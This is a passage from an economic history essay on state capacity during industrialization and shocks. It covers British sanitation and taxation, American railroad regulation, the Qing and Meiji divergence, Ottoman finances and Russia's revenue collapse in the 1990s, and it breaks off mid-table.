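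Disease was the slowest problem to improve. England's urban population grew from 4.2 million around 1820 to 14 million around 1870. The Public Health Act of 1848 created a General Board of Health and let towns set up local boards to build drains and supply water. The General Board could impose a local board only where more than 23 people in 1,000 died each year. Many local taxpayers objected to the cost, and Parliament abolished the General Board in 1858. Sanitary duties did not become compulsory across the country until the 1870s.

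Life expectancy in large towns followed a similar timetable, as Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, shows:

| Life expectancy at birth, in years | 1838–44 | 1851–60 | 1861–70 | 1871–80 | 1881–90 | 1891–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 28 | 30 | 29 | 32 | 35 | 36 |
| Liverpool | 27 | 27 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Average of seven large towns | 33 | 33 | 33 | 35 | 37 | 39 |

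Average life expectancy did not change for two decades after the 1848 Public Health Act, then rose by six years by the end of the century. The historian Simon Szreter blames the delay on town governments run by shopkeepers who wanted low taxes, and credits the improvement to working men getting the vote in the late 1860s. Davenport disputes this because deaths among young children also rose in rural parishes and in Stockholm, which was hardly growing. She suspects that scarlet fever became more dangerous in the 1830s and milder after 1870. The disease caused 14.8% of deaths at ages one to four in England and Wales in the 1860s, but only 3.6% in the 1880s.

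Sewers and clean water probably helped as well. *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline* links spending on sewers to lower death rates after 1880, and spending on water to fewer infant and child deaths between 1845 and 1884. But Hinde and Harris found that deaths from typhoid, typhus and tuberculosis fell in parallel in town and country, which urban drains cannot explain. The 25-year lag was therefore due partly to slow government and partly to a disease that no government could control.

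Industrial towns were also less deadly than earlier towns. In *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870*, Davenport (2021) reports that London's Quakers, a fairly prosperous group, had a life expectancy of about 21 years in the early eighteenth century. That is lower than Liverpool's life expectancy at its worst. The British state had never controlled urban disease, so it did not lose control of it during industrialization.

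### Why British revenue held up

In 1815, at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, Britain's public finances looked to be in worse condition than its towns. Government debt was close to 180% of GDP and interest took nearly two-fifths of revenue, according to *300 years of UK public finance data* from the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster. A large fall in tax receipts could have been disastrous. Taxes fell as a share of GDP over the next century, but this was because the economy grew and Parliament chose to tax it lightly.

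| Taxes as a share of GDP | Central government | Central and local |
|---|---|---|
| Eighteenth-century average | 8% | – |
| After the Napoleonic Wars | 12% | – |
| 1891 | 5.8% | 8.9% |
| 1913 | 6.6% | 10.5% |

The first two rows are OBR figures, and the last two come from the tax totals in *United Kingdom Central Government and Local Authority Revenue*. The two series may not match exactly, but the fall between them is too large to be explained by different definitions. The fall exaggerates how much government shrank, because debt was down to 29% of GDP by 1913–14, which meant far less revenue went on interest, and because local authorities were raising over a third of all taxes.

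The new economy was easy to tax. Wage earners bought tea, beer and tobacco, which officials could tax at a port or brewery, and business profits grew quickly. In 1842 the prime minister, Robert Peel, brought back the income tax, at about 3% on incomes above £150 a year, to replace the revenue he was losing by cutting import duties. He and his successors removed duties on more than 700 goods. Customs and excise fell from 70% of receipts in 1820–21 to less than half by the end of the century. Central taxes on income and capital tripled between 1891 and 1913.

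Peel revived an income tax that William Pitt had introduced in 1799 to pay for the war with France. Parliament had scrapped it in 1816 because people hated it. That the state could restore the tax 26 years later shows it had not lost the capacity to collect it.

Britain could also borrow. Before the Bank of England opened in 1694, goldsmiths had charged the government up to 30% interest. *Political Transformations and Public Finances* (2012) finds that deficits grew in every major war from 1688 to 1815 and fell after each one, which gave lenders reason to expect repayment. Towns later borrowed for public works. *Sanitary Investment and the Decline of Mortality in England and Wales, 1817-1914* (Harris, 2018) finds that Leeds, Liverpool and Manchester all applied for large sanitary loans shortly before their death rates started to fall, though this pattern did not hold everywhere.

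In *Trusting Leviathan*, the historian Martin Daunton argues that holding taxes down made people trust the state and accept the tax system as fair. The First World War tested that trust, as tax revenue rose from 13% of GDP (on a broader measure than the table's) to 20% in 1917–18 and the number of income-tax payers tripled. The government borrowed far more than it raised in new taxes, so lenders' trust mattered at least as much as taxpayers'. But the state could plainly raise much more in tax than its low peacetime share suggested.

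### When a company can outspend a court

In the United States, lawsuits were the main legal remedy for industrial harm. An injured worker or a farmer whose crops were burned by a locomotive could sue for damages. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, argue that this worked while firms were small. In 1832 a large but incomplete survey found only 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000. By 1917 there were 278 firms with more than $20 million. A firm of that size could hire better lawyers, delay a case for years, get friendly judges appointed or pay bribes.

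Their model compares three ways of making a firm take a precaution, such as fitting better brakes. Under strict liability, the firm pays whenever an accident happens. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if there is an accident and it took no precaution. Under regulation, an inspector fines it for missing brakes whether or not anyone has been hurt. In each case the fine has to be large enough to make the precaution worth buying:

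**smallest effective fine = cost of the precaution ÷ how much the precaution reduces the chance of a fine**

The firm can also pay to subvert the case, and will do so whenever that costs less than the fine. Suppose brakes cost a small firm $10,000 and cut its chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. Suppose also that an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing missing brakes, and that subverting a case costs $300,000 for a firm of any size.

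| | Small firm | Ten times larger | Twenty times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest effective fine under regulation | $20,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Under negligence | $100,000 | $1 million | $2 million |
| Under strict liability | $200,000 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Cost of subverting the case | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| What works | all three | regulation only | nothing |

Inspectors can use small fines because they catch offenders often, but accidents are rare, so courts must impose large fines, which firms have more reason to fight. Regulation also has a drawback, since an inspector who cannot tell firms apart will make some of them buy brakes that don't help them. Once a firm is large enough, or officials are weak enough, any rule will fail, and enforcing it only wastes money on bribes and lawyers. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore advise states with very little law and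 order to regulate less.

Plenty of evidence suggests that industrialists subverted courts and legislatures. When Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould fought over the Erie railroad, each acquired his own judges and legislators, and Gould won by paying larger bribes to more members of the New York legislature. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and around 40% received nothing. But many of these stories come from campaigning journalists, and compensation was low partly because, under the legal doctrine of the time, a family could lose its claim if a colleague of the worker had been careless.

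The theory's weak point is its assumption that regulators are harder to subvert than judges. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* counters that neither is better in general, because both can be biased or bought. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that industries later captured some of their regulators, but think corrupt judges were the greater danger around 1900. Their model also predicts reform years before it came. They attribute the delay to two causes: few voters had been directly affected until industry spread, and reformers needed a national audience. Cheap magazines such as *McClure's*, which could attack big companies without relying on local businesses for support, provided that audience and so helped the government gain capacity.

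### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Railroads were the first industry to outgrow American courts and state governments. Track in operation grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). In 1871 a locomotive hit a stationary train at Revere, near Boston, and killed 29 passengers. The railroad was liable for negligence, but investigators found that it had broken no law. Massachusetts had set up an expert railroad commission two years earlier, and other states followed. But these commissions could do little about railroads that charged some customers unfairly high rates on interstate journeys, and in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states had no authority over such journeys.

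Congress responded in 1887 by creating the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the first modern federal regulatory agency. Its five commissioners served fixed terms, and the president could not dismiss them without cause. (In June 2026 the Supreme Court stopped allowing Congress to give expert agencies this kind of protection.) The ICC could compel testimony, examine railroads' books and require them all to keep accounts in the same form. It also believed it could set rates, but in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not, because Congress had not explicitly granted that power. By the late 1890s the commission did little more than collect data.

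The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) explicit power to set rates, and the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 strengthened that power. Judges began to ask whether the commission had enough evidence and had followed a fair procedure, instead of deciding for themselves whether a rate was wise. In 1912 the Supreme Court upheld the commission's demand for uniform accounts. Officials could hardly have judged what a reasonable rate was without them.

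This history fits Glaeser and Shleifer's theory only in part. They argue that companies find it harder to defeat an organized agency in court than an injured individual, yet railroads defeated the ICC for a decade. The railroads did not need to bribe anyone, because the statute was vague and the judges distrusted regulation. Congress took 19 years to rewrite the law, after which the commission became effective.

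### Officials who passed an exam

To resist subversion, an agency also needs staff who do not owe their jobs to the people it regulates. In nineteenth-century America, parties gave government jobs to their supporters, and businesses could buy influence through the party. New York's party boss William Tweed appointed a judge, Albert Cardozo, who let several hundred criminals go free because they were useful to Tweed's organization. Congress passed the Pendleton Act in 1883, after a disappointed office-seeker killed President James Garfield. The act at first required exams for about a tenth of federal jobs, and later presidents extended it to many more. Glaeser and Shleifer interpret this reform as raising the cost of subversion, since a company that bought influence with a party no longer gained influence over government officials as well.

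British ministers also gave jobs to friends and allies. In 1854 a report by Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan recommended open exams and promotion on merit. A new commission began testing candidates the next year, but ministers still chose who could sit the exam. Most departments did not open their exams to everyone until 1870.

### Was Britain's head start decisive?

A common explanation for Britain's success is that it already had an unusually capable state before industrialization. The historian John Brewer described its excise officers, who toured the country assessing taxes on goods such as beer and soap, as the government's most proficient revenue officials. Dal Bó, Hutková and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Sinews of Power*, accept that Britain's fiscal capacity was large but dispute where the money came from. They used the original ledgers to separate taxes on domestic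 goods from taxes on goods that crossed the border. Traded goods provided about 40% of indirect taxes early in the eighteenth century and more than half around 1800, much of it from tea, tobacco and sugar. Officials could collect a lot of this in ports, especially London, which required less reach into the country than Brewer's account implies.

Britain's fiscal strength did not quickly turn into other kinds of capacity. In 1780 the government could pay £50,000 for a single warship, ten times the cost of England's largest factory. Half a century later it appointed only four people to inspect all the mills. Hanson and Sigman find that the parts of state capacity rise and fall together. That may hold over a century, but in Britain the other parts lagged fiscal capacity by decades.

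The United States also counts against the claim that a long head start was essential. Its federal government was small before industrialization and relied mainly on tariffs and taxes on alcohol and tobacco until a constitutional amendment secured the income tax in 1913. It had nothing like Britain's excise service, yet its revenue did not collapse. But it had no strong neighbour to fear, so it could manage with a weaker state than Britain could. Meiji Japan is stronger evidence against the claim, because it built a new tax system within a few years of its 1868 revolution.

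Britain and the United States both had time to respond. The dates below involve some judgement, especially about when a law first had real force, but the delays are long under any reasonable choice of dates.

| Problem | First national measure | Measure with real force | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child labour in British mills | 1802 | 1833 | 31 |
| Disease in British towns | 1848 | 1875 | 27 |
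| Patronage in British government | 1855 | 1870 | 15 |
| Railroad rates in the United States | 1887 | 1906 | 19 |

Each first measure was too weak, and legislators learned this by watching it fail. They had time to learn because industrialization spread over generations and enlarged the tax base as it went. Britain's early fiscal capacity probably helped it survive the debts of 1815, but a state with the same institutions would have been in much more danger if its revenue had halved during the 31 years it waited for its first factory inspectors.

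## Why did Japan's state survive the arrival of industrial powers when China's did not?

Britain and the United States industrialized over several generations, without pressure from a more advanced country. China and Japan encountered industrial technology on foreign warships. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839–42, and in 1853 an American squadron sailed into what is now Tokyo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. China and Japan both then signed treaties that gave up their right to set import tariffs and exempted foreigners from local courts.

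By 1912 China's Qing dynasty had fallen, while Japan had a national government, a conscript army and a navy that had beaten China's. Yet China had seemed better prepared when the industrial powers arrived. The Qing, in power since 1644, recruited officials by examination and posted them to provinces and counties under a single emperor. Japan then had no national army or treasury. Its most powerful lord, the shogun, directly ruled only about 15% of the country, and some 260 other lords kept their own soldiers, taxes and laws.

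The Qing state was centralized but collected little revenue. *State Capacity in Imperial China* (Guan, Ma and Zhai, 2023) estimates that its central revenue was below 2% of GDP. Revenue per head fell by almost half between the late seventeenth century and the Opium War.

| Central revenue per head, in grams of silver a year | 1650–99 | 1700–49 | 1750–99 | 1800–49 | 1850–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
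| China | 10.4 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| England | 45.1 | 93.5 | 158.4 | 303.8 | 344.1 |

These estimates are preliminary, but the gap is far too wide for measurement error to explain. It was partly a choice, as the dynasty kept to a customary target of about 40 million taels (a tael was roughly 37 grams of silver). In On Humans' *The Eastern Path to Modernity*, the economic historian Debin Ma says the Qing government had more than two years' tax revenue locked in a Beijing vault.

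Japan's lords taxed more heavily than China's government did. *Asia's Little Divergence* (Sng and Moriguchi, 2014) estimates that on the eve of the Opium War, taxes took no more than 2% of national income in China and over 15% in the lands that the shogun ruled directly. Both percentages are probably too high, because the calculation assumes that people produced only enough to eat, but it makes the same assumption for both countries. Japan had much more fiscal capacity than China, although it was divided among hundreds of rulers instead of held by one.

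### Why a threat can unite a small country and divide a large one

*Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) attributes the two outcomes to each country's size and the number of directions from which enemies could attack. Its model treats a country as a line with taxable income spread evenly along it. An enemy attacks at one end or both, and the damage weakens as it spreads inland. The government chooses where to put its base and how much military strength to build there, and this strength also fades with distance. If the government leaves a long enough stretch undefended, the people there revolt and the government falls.

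**net revenue = taxes − fixed cost of a government − θ × strength²**

The term θ sets how expensive strength is. Because strength enters as a square, doubling it quadruples the cost.

A single government does best when the only threat comes from one end of the country. It can put its base near the dangerous frontier, spend taxes from the whole country there and pay the fixed cost once. China's main enemies had long been nomads from the northern steppe, and the dynasty kept its capital and a disproportionate number of its county offices in the north, although more people lived in the south.

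When a country is threatened from both ends, a single government has to move its base towards the middle and build enough strength to reach both frontiers. A short country can afford this, and having two governments would waste money on a second administration. In a long country, the distances make it ruinously expensive, and two governments that each guard one frontier cost far less.

Koyama and colleagues give China a length of 18, for its 18 core provinces, and Japan a length of 2, for its two main regions. The table uses their numbers, with a threat of 20 from the steppe and 5 at each frontier that Western navies exposed. The last row adds a hypothetical country half as long as Japan.

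| Net revenue | One government | Two governments, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, no threat | 10 | 0 |
| Japan, threats at both ends | 3 | −2 |
| China, steppe threat only | 136 | 126 |
| China, steppe and naval threats | −465 | 125 |
| Half of Japan's length, threats at both ends | −2 | −12 |

In the model, a unified China that faces only the steppe needs a strength of 18, which costs 34. If it must also guard the coast, it needs a strength of 80 at its base so that enough remains at each distant frontier. The cost rises to 635, more than three times the whole country's tax revenue. Japan's divided government breaks even in peacetime but cannot pay for defence, so its rulers have to unite to survive. A very small country fails either way, which is the model's explanation for why Korea, Vietnam and the sultanate of Sulu lost their independence.

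The model also covers reforms such as land surveys and school systems. These create losers who resist, so a government can impose them only where it has some strength. A unified Japan already has strength everywhere and can reform without building up more. In a divided China, the northern government's strength runs out within the first three of its nine provinces. It would have to build up strength in the interior before it could reform there, and would do so only if it expected a large return. Its ministers could reasonably disagree about whether to expect one.

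Koyama and colleagues chose these numbers to keep net revenue near zero, so the example illustrates their argument but does not test it. They also offer a parallel from the ninth century, when Viking raids helped unify England, while attacks by Vikings, Magyars and Muslim forces helped break up the much larger Carolingian empire.

The result for China also depends on how quickly power fades with distance, and railways and telegraphs slow that loss. Facing the same threats, a unified China covers its costs once its power fades less than half as fast. The industrial technology that exposed China's coast could therefore also have held the country together, if the government had built enough of it in time.

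### How the Qing court lost its provinces

The court handed power to the provinces, as the model predicts, but a rebellion at home first forced it to. The imperial army could not stop the Taiping Rebellion, which swept southern China from 1850 to 1864, so the court let provincial scholar-generals raise their own armies and pay for them with the *lijin*, a new tax on goods in transit. Beijing had previously controlled how provinces spent the taxes they collected, but afterwards each province sent Beijing an agreed sum and kept the rest.

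China faced foreign pressure by land and by sea at the same time. In 1858, while British and French forces were attacking, it gave Russia 600,000 square kilometres in the north to avoid a second war. In 1874 senior officials argued over whether to defend the land frontier or the coast first. The court made two provincial governors-general responsible for the northern and southern seas, and provincial officials led the building of new fleets, shipyards and arsenals.

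The court never fully accepted this arrangement. Provinces still needed its approval to create new administrative bodies, and it undermined governors who grew too prominent. In 1870 it sent Zeng Guofan, a hero of the war against the Taiping, to investigate a massacre of Christians in Tianjin, then failed to support him when conservatives called him a traitor. China therefore had neither a strong centre nor provinces free to reform themselves. The Fuzhou shipyard, one of the most important new projects, had to rely on improvised local funding because it had no central budget.

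Railways show how slowly Beijing's reach grew. The authorities dismantled China's first working line, the 14.5-kilometre Wusong Railway, in 1877 amid local unrest. Many people feared that railways would bring land grabs and put porters out of work. By 1894 Japan had more than 3,000 kilometres of track, while China, a far larger country, had only a few hundred.

Japan defeated China in the war of 1894–95, took Taiwan and made China pay a large indemnity. After eight foreign powers invaded during the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, the court announced reforms of government, schools and the army similar to Japan's. One reform created provincial assemblies. When soldiers mutinied at Wuchang in 1911, the assemblies helped lead their provinces to independence, and the dynasty ended the next year.

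Much of the capacity that Beijing lacked existed in the provinces, where part of it had moved decades before the central state collapsed. The state's reported silver income rose from 105 million taels in 1903 to 235 million in 1908, as provinces that expected a fiscal reform declared revenue they had previously concealed. Local government also continued through the warlord era of 1916–28. Provincial strongmen built new offices to tax, regulate markets and provide services, but they fought one another constantly, and few could keep the peace as the German princes had after the Reformation.

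### How Japan's lords became one government

Western ships also attacked Japan, but they targeted individual lords. In the early 1860s they shelled the Satsuma domain's capital, Kagoshima, and then the Choshu domain. Coastal lords bought guns and cast cannon until they ran short of money. The shogun and his opponents both concluded that the country needed a single government, but they fought over who would lead it. In the Meiji Restoration of 1868, Satsuma, Choshu and two other large domains overthrew the shogun in the name of the emperor.

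The winners had promised to expel the foreigners, but once in power they copied them, continuing a programme that the shogun's officials had begun. They turned the domains into prefectures under the central government, disarmed the samurai (the hereditary warrior class) and converted their rice stipends into government bonds. Between 1871 and 1873 they introduced a new currency, a land tax, public schooling and conscription. From 1876 every prefecture had to pass its surplus revenue to the finance ministry, while Chinese provinces were keeping theirs.

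Ordinary Japanese people resisted much as Chinese people did. Some rioters believed that the government was draining people's blood and sending it to foreigners along the telegraph wires. As many as 100,000 farmers joined some of the uprisings of the 1870s. The government crushed these uprisings and often executed the leaders, and in 1877 it defeated the last great samurai revolt, in Satsuma. It also made concessions where it could. It cut the land tax from 3% of a plot's value to 2.5% in 1877, and in 1880 it reduced compulsory schooling from eight years to three.

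Japan's new government had military force before it had much revenue. According to Guan and colleagues, its central revenue was modest at first, even by Chinese standards, and depended more heavily on the land tax than China's did. Revenue grew rapidly only in the 1890s, helped by taxes on goods such as alcohol and possibly by China's war indemnity. Japan's early gain was that one government controlled the taxes and soldiers that hundreds of lords had controlled before.

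### Were officials, ideas or foreign debts to blame?

Sng and Moriguchi agree that size mattered, but they look at how well a ruler could watch his own officials. This is an agency problem, the difficulty of making officials serve a ruler who cannot see everything they do. In their model, a local official collects the ruler's tax and adds an illegal surcharge for himself. The ruler audits some regions and fines the officials he catches. Peasants revolt if the tax and the surcharge together exceed a limit, so the more officials take, the less the ruler can. If the chance that an audit uncovers the surcharge equals the square of the surcharge rate, an official does best to choose:

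**surcharge rate = output ÷ (2 × chance of an audit × fine)**

A ruler with more regions can audit a smaller share of them. Suppose peasants tolerate a total of 40%, the fine is 1,000, and the chance of an audit is 50% in a small country and 20% in a large one.

| | Small country | Large country |
|---|---|---|
| Surcharge rate when output is 100 | 10% | 25% |
| Ruler's revenue | 30 | 15 |
| Surcharge rate when output is 120 | 12% | 30% |
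| Ruler's revenue | 33.6 | 12 |

Growth makes stealing more profitable but no riskier, so the large country's ruler loses revenue as his subjects grow richer. This result holds only if fines do not rise with the economy, but it resembles what happened. Qing revenue peaked in the first half of the eighteenth century, then declined while the population kept growing. The shogun's revenue rose with the population in his lands and levelled off when the population did.

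The shogun had to monitor 40 to 50 local magistrates, while the Chinese emperor had to monitor about 1,500. By one estimate, a typical Chinese magistrate in the early nineteenth century took in 30,000 taels a year illegally. Across all magistrates, that would total 45 million taels, more than the 40 million in silver that reached the state. Records from Japan suggest that villagers spent 1.0% to 1.6% of their output on bribes and gifts to tax officials. In an unusually serious case that the shogun's government prosecuted, one village spent 12.8%.

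"Corruption" may be partly the wrong word for the Chinese payments. Guan and colleagues explain that counties lacked adequate budgets, so magistrates used irregular charges to run their offices. In the 1720s the Yongzheng emperor legalized one such surcharge to fund local administration. His successor's government took the money, and magistrates went back to unofficial levies. Peasants therefore paid for some local government that did not appear in the central accounts, but Beijing could not direct it.

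Poor supervision helps to explain why China had so little money when it met the foreign powers, but not why Japan's lords gave up their domains. In the economic history blog post *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence*, Pseudoerasmus (2014) objects that fiscal capacity does not explain the crucial difference, which was that a substantial part of Japan's elite was ready for radical change much earlier than China's.

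Ma and Rubin (2024), in *Ideology and economic change*, try to explain that readiness. They define ideology as people's shared beliefs about which actions lead to which results, and rulers use it to justify their power. A centralized government can explain away bad news and protect the old beliefs, while competing rulers in a divided country respond more readily to a shock. Ma and Rubin add that borrowing a foreign system requires guesswork, since outsiders can see that it works but not which parts matter. Japan, for example, copied Western hairstyles along with Western industry. China could later learn from Japan, whose culture was much closer to its own. It had a reason to do so after Japan defeated it in 1895, because its official beliefs could not explain the defeat.

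This account treats Japan's divisions as an advantage, while the geopolitical model treats them as a weakness that the foreign threat removes. Both can be true, because separate domains could learn from their own defeats and act without the shogun's permission, as Satsuma and Choshu did, and then had to merge to defend the country. But Ma and Rubin must explain why the defeats of 1842 and 1860 changed so little in China, and they do so partly by treating the defeat of 1895 as a different kind of event. Koyama and colleagues reverse cause and effect, so that a country's size and the danger it faces shape its attitude to reform, and a comparison of two countries cannot settle which came first.

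The historian Peer Vries credits Japan's rise to a state determined to develop the country. Koyama (2020), in a review of Vries's book, replies that individual officials across Asia, including Li Hongzhang in China, also wanted development. Their success depended on whether they could win over or defeat the people who profited from the old order, and Koyama thinks historians still need to explain which coalition made that possible in Japan.

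Foreign treaties and debts are a weaker explanation for the initial difference. Japan also signed treaties that took away its control of tariffs, and it reformed under them. China's heaviest payments came after the two countries had diverged. China lost a war to Japan and owed it 200 million taels under the peace treaty of 1895. After the Boxer Rebellion, it owed the foreign powers 450 million taels over 39 years, more than four times the income that the Qing state reported for 1903. These debts did much to weaken the dynasty in its last years, and the first of them strengthened Japan.

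### The Ottoman Empire's late recovery

The finances of the Ottoman Empire, another large state with enemies on several sides, are a hard test for any theory that large states must decentralize. Karaman and Pamuk (2010), in *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective, 1500–1914*, used surviving budgets to measure how much money reached the central treasury. In silver terms, central revenue was only slightly higher in the 1780s than in the 1560s, but it then grew more than fifteenfold by the First World War.

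For two centuries, much of the tax collected in the Ottoman Empire never reached the capital. The government depended on tax farming, in which private investors bought the right to collect taxes and kept part of them. The treasury's share of taxes paid fell from 46% in 1527–28 to 25% in 1661–62. In the eighteenth century, roughly two-thirds of net revenue went to tax farmers, financiers and senior officials. Local notables also had their own armed men, so the sultan could not easily dismiss them. Between 1700 and 1780, Russia's army grew from 52,000 men to 408,000 and Austria's from 62,000 to 253,000. The Ottoman army shrank slightly, to 120,000, and began to lose most of its wars.

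Defeat led the Ottoman sultans to centralize. In 1826 Mahmud II destroyed the janissaries, the old infantry corps that had blocked reform. The new army grew from about 2,000 men around 1800 to 120,000 in the late 1830s, and in 1831 he ordered a census and land survey to find men and money for it. He paid for his wars by removing more than 80% of the silver from the currency, and prices rose more than fivefold. In 1839 the government tried to abolish tax farming, but it had too few provincial officials to replace the tax farmers. Revenue collapsed, and the government had to bring the tax farmers back.

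The treasury nevertheless received a growing share of taxes over the rest of the century. Karaman and Pamuk credit modern military methods, new forms of administration and railways rather than a bargain with the notables or a parliament, which barely met before 1908. The fifteenfold figure overstates the gain because silver lost much of its value after 1870. But revenue per head also rose steeply relative to workers' wages.

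This recovery counts against the simplest reading of the geopolitical model, because a large empire became more centralized while under attack from several directions. The recovery fits the model better if technology can make distance less of an obstacle, as in the calculation for China above. The empire had also shrunk when Serbia and Greece broke away.

Higher revenue did not make the Ottoman government secure. It began borrowing in Europe in 1854 to pay for the Crimean War, spent most of the loans on its armed forces and defaulted in 1876. In 1881 its creditors halved the debt in exchange for control of major taxes, which the Ottoman Public Debt Administration collected until the First World War. Those taxes were worth about 2% of GDP, the same share as Qing China's entire central revenue.

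European governments were also collecting more revenue, largely because their economies were growing faster, so the Ottomans never closed the gap. The Ottomans' extra revenue probably kept the empire together until 1914. It then joined the losing side in the First World War and ended in 1922. Austria-Hungary and Russia, which had centralized their finances earlier, collapsed before it did.

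## How did the Russian state lose control of taxes, money and force in the 1990s?

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Over the next seven years Russia, the largest of its 15 successor states, lost much of its ability to collect taxes, control its money and punish violence. The causes were mainly political and economic. The Communist Party lost its monopoly on power, the republics broke away, and reformers tried to replace central planning with markets within a few years.

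The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that Soviet institutions suited an economy that was catching up by copying known industrial methods, because planners could manage standardized production. Computing rewarded trying many ideas at once, as start-ups did in Silicon Valley, but its Soviet counterpart, Zelenograd, was run by officials in Moscow. Planners also had no benchmark for judging a factory's performance when its technology was new. This may explain why the Soviet economy stagnated and its leaders attempted reform, but not why the tax system failed within a few years. Russia is therefore a poor test of what new technology does to states, but a much better test of what happens when a government's way of raising money suddenly stops working.

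### Taxes without taxpayers

The Soviet government owned almost every firm and set prices and wages, so it hardly needed tax law. McKinnon explained in *Financial Control in the Transition from Classical Socialism to a Market Economy* (March 1991) that the government could take a firm's surplus directly. Each firm kept its money at the state bank and could not spend it without permission, so any surplus stayed there until the government took it. Households used cash, which circulated separately. Much of the rest of the revenue came from the turnover tax, which Alexeev and Conrad describe in *Tax reform in Central and Eastern Europe* as the gap between the price the state charged buyers and the price it paid suppliers. Employers quoted wages after tax, so many workers may not have known that they paid any.

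*Transition and the Changing Role of Government* (Tanzi 1999) gives three reasons why Soviet taxes were easy to collect. Officials knew from the plan what each firm would produce and at what price, the central bank processed payments, and a few large firms produced most of the output. Even then, managers could bargain with tax officials over how much to pay. The Soviet state raised 47.3% of GDP in 1985, more than most rich countries do today, but its officials never learned how to find reluctant taxpayers, work out what they owed and make them pay.

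Government revenue began to fall before the Soviet Union collapsed. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took office in 1985, state firms gained more freedom, and by 1989 revenue was down to 41% of GDP. The economist McKinnon attributes about half of the drop to smaller payments from state firms and the rest to special factors such as lower sales of alcohol and oil. He warned that a government that gives up control of its property also gives away its tax base. He wanted a working tax service in place before the government freed prices and privatized firms. *Soviet transition to capitalism in wrong order, economist says* (Stanford University News Service, October 1991) reported his view that the Soviets had reversed this order, with encouragement from Western economists.

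China's experience supports part of his argument. Its revenue fell even further as it loosened control, from 34.4% of national income in 1978 to 19.0% in 1989. But China cut its spending heavily, and its official deficit stayed at 2% to 3% of national income. The Soviet government kept spending about half of GDP, and by 1988–89 its deficit was around 10%.

In 1991 the Soviet republics stopped sending tax revenue to Moscow, according to the Carnegie Endowment (1999), and began issuing their own ruble credits. A republic that issued more credit could claim more of the Soviet Union's goods, while everyone shared the resulting inflation, so each had reason to issue as much as it could. Boris Yeltsin, then president of the Russian republic, also freed Russia's regions from having to pass taxes up to the Soviet budget (Easter 2002, *Politics of Revenue Extraction in Post-Communist States*). This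 helped him defeat Gorbachev, but within two years several of the same regions were withholding taxes from his government.

Yeltsin's new government inherited ministries that had never run a country, because the Party had made the important decisions and appointments. *State Building in Post-Soviet Russia* (Stavrakis, 1993) describes what remained after the Party disappeared as a mass of unconnected and incomplete bureaucracies. Stavrakis blames the reformers around Yegor Gaidar, who led economic policy in 1992, for concentrating on prices and credit while neglecting to train a civil service.

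Gaidar freed most prices in January 1992, and privatization followed. Together, these reforms removed all three of Tanzi's conditions. Officials no longer knew what firms produced or charged, payments no longer had to pass through the central bank, and tax offices that had dealt with a few cooperative enterprises now faced hundreds of thousands of uncooperative ones. High inflation also reduced the real value of taxes that firms paid late.

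Some of the revenue loss resulted from deliberate policy. Cheasty (1996), in *The Revenue Decline in the Countries of the Former Soviet Union*, notes that effective profit taxes had averaged about 55% in 1990, and that the new governments cut the main rate to 35% or less. They also opened their borders to trade when they had few customs posts. But Cheasty argues that the governments had not decided to do less, because they badly needed money for restructuring and welfare. Russian public spending was still 43% of GDP in 1995, which suggests that the state was losing income rather than giving up its tasks.

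### How unpaid bills replaced money

Firms that could not or would not pay their suppliers ran up arrears (overdue debts). In the first four months of 1992, arrears between Russian firms reached 100% of GDP. The government collected less tax as a result, because a seller usually owed tax only once the buyer had paid.

That rule also made it easy to cheat on value-added tax (VAT), a tax on sales at each stage of production. Alexeev and Conrad describe how firms did this. Suppose a buyer owes 1,000 for some goods and the VAT rate is 15%. Instead of paying, the buyer "lends" the seller 1,000. The seller then defaults on the loan and the buyer defaults on the bill. The seller has the money and the buyer has the goods, but on paper the buyer never paid, so the government loses 150 in tax.

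In 1995 the government tried to stop inflation by fixing the exchange rate and tightening credit. *Dismantling Russia's Nonpayments System* (Pinto, Drebentsov and Morozov, 2000) argues that this failed because officials were also trying to keep loss-making factories open. They had cut explicit subsidies, so they let factories run up debts for gas, electricity and taxes instead. Energy companies could not disconnect customers who didn't pay, and recovered some of the cost by withholding their own taxes. The government then fell behind on its own bills and cancelled some of them against the taxes companies owed, an arrangement known as a tax offset.

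Pinto and colleagues estimated that the energy monopolies alone provided a hidden subsidy worth 4% of GDP a year. The government borrowed at very high interest rates to replace the missing cash. Those rates left firms with even less cash, so they paid fewer bills and the government had to borrow again.

Goods and promises to pay replaced rubles in many transactions. By August 1998, barter accounted for half of all contracts in industry, and arrears were more than three times the money supply (Popov, 2004, *The State in the New Russia (1992-2004)*). Banks, large companies and regional governments also issued *veksels*, promissory notes that people used as money. The central bank could limit the supply of rubles but had no control over these substitutes.

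Ickes and Gaddy (1998) argued in *Beyond a Bailout* that barter disguised worthless production, and called the result a "virtual economy". In their simplified model, a factory uses 100 rubles' worth of labour and 100 rubles' worth of gas to make goods that would sell for only 100. It declares the goods to be worth 300 and divides them three ways.

| Who receives a third of the goods | Declared value | Market value |
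|---|---|---|
| Gas company, which hands them to the government as its own tax | 100 | 33 |
| Government, as the factory's tax | 100 | 33 |
| Workers, after the factory sells the goods for cash | 100 | 33 |

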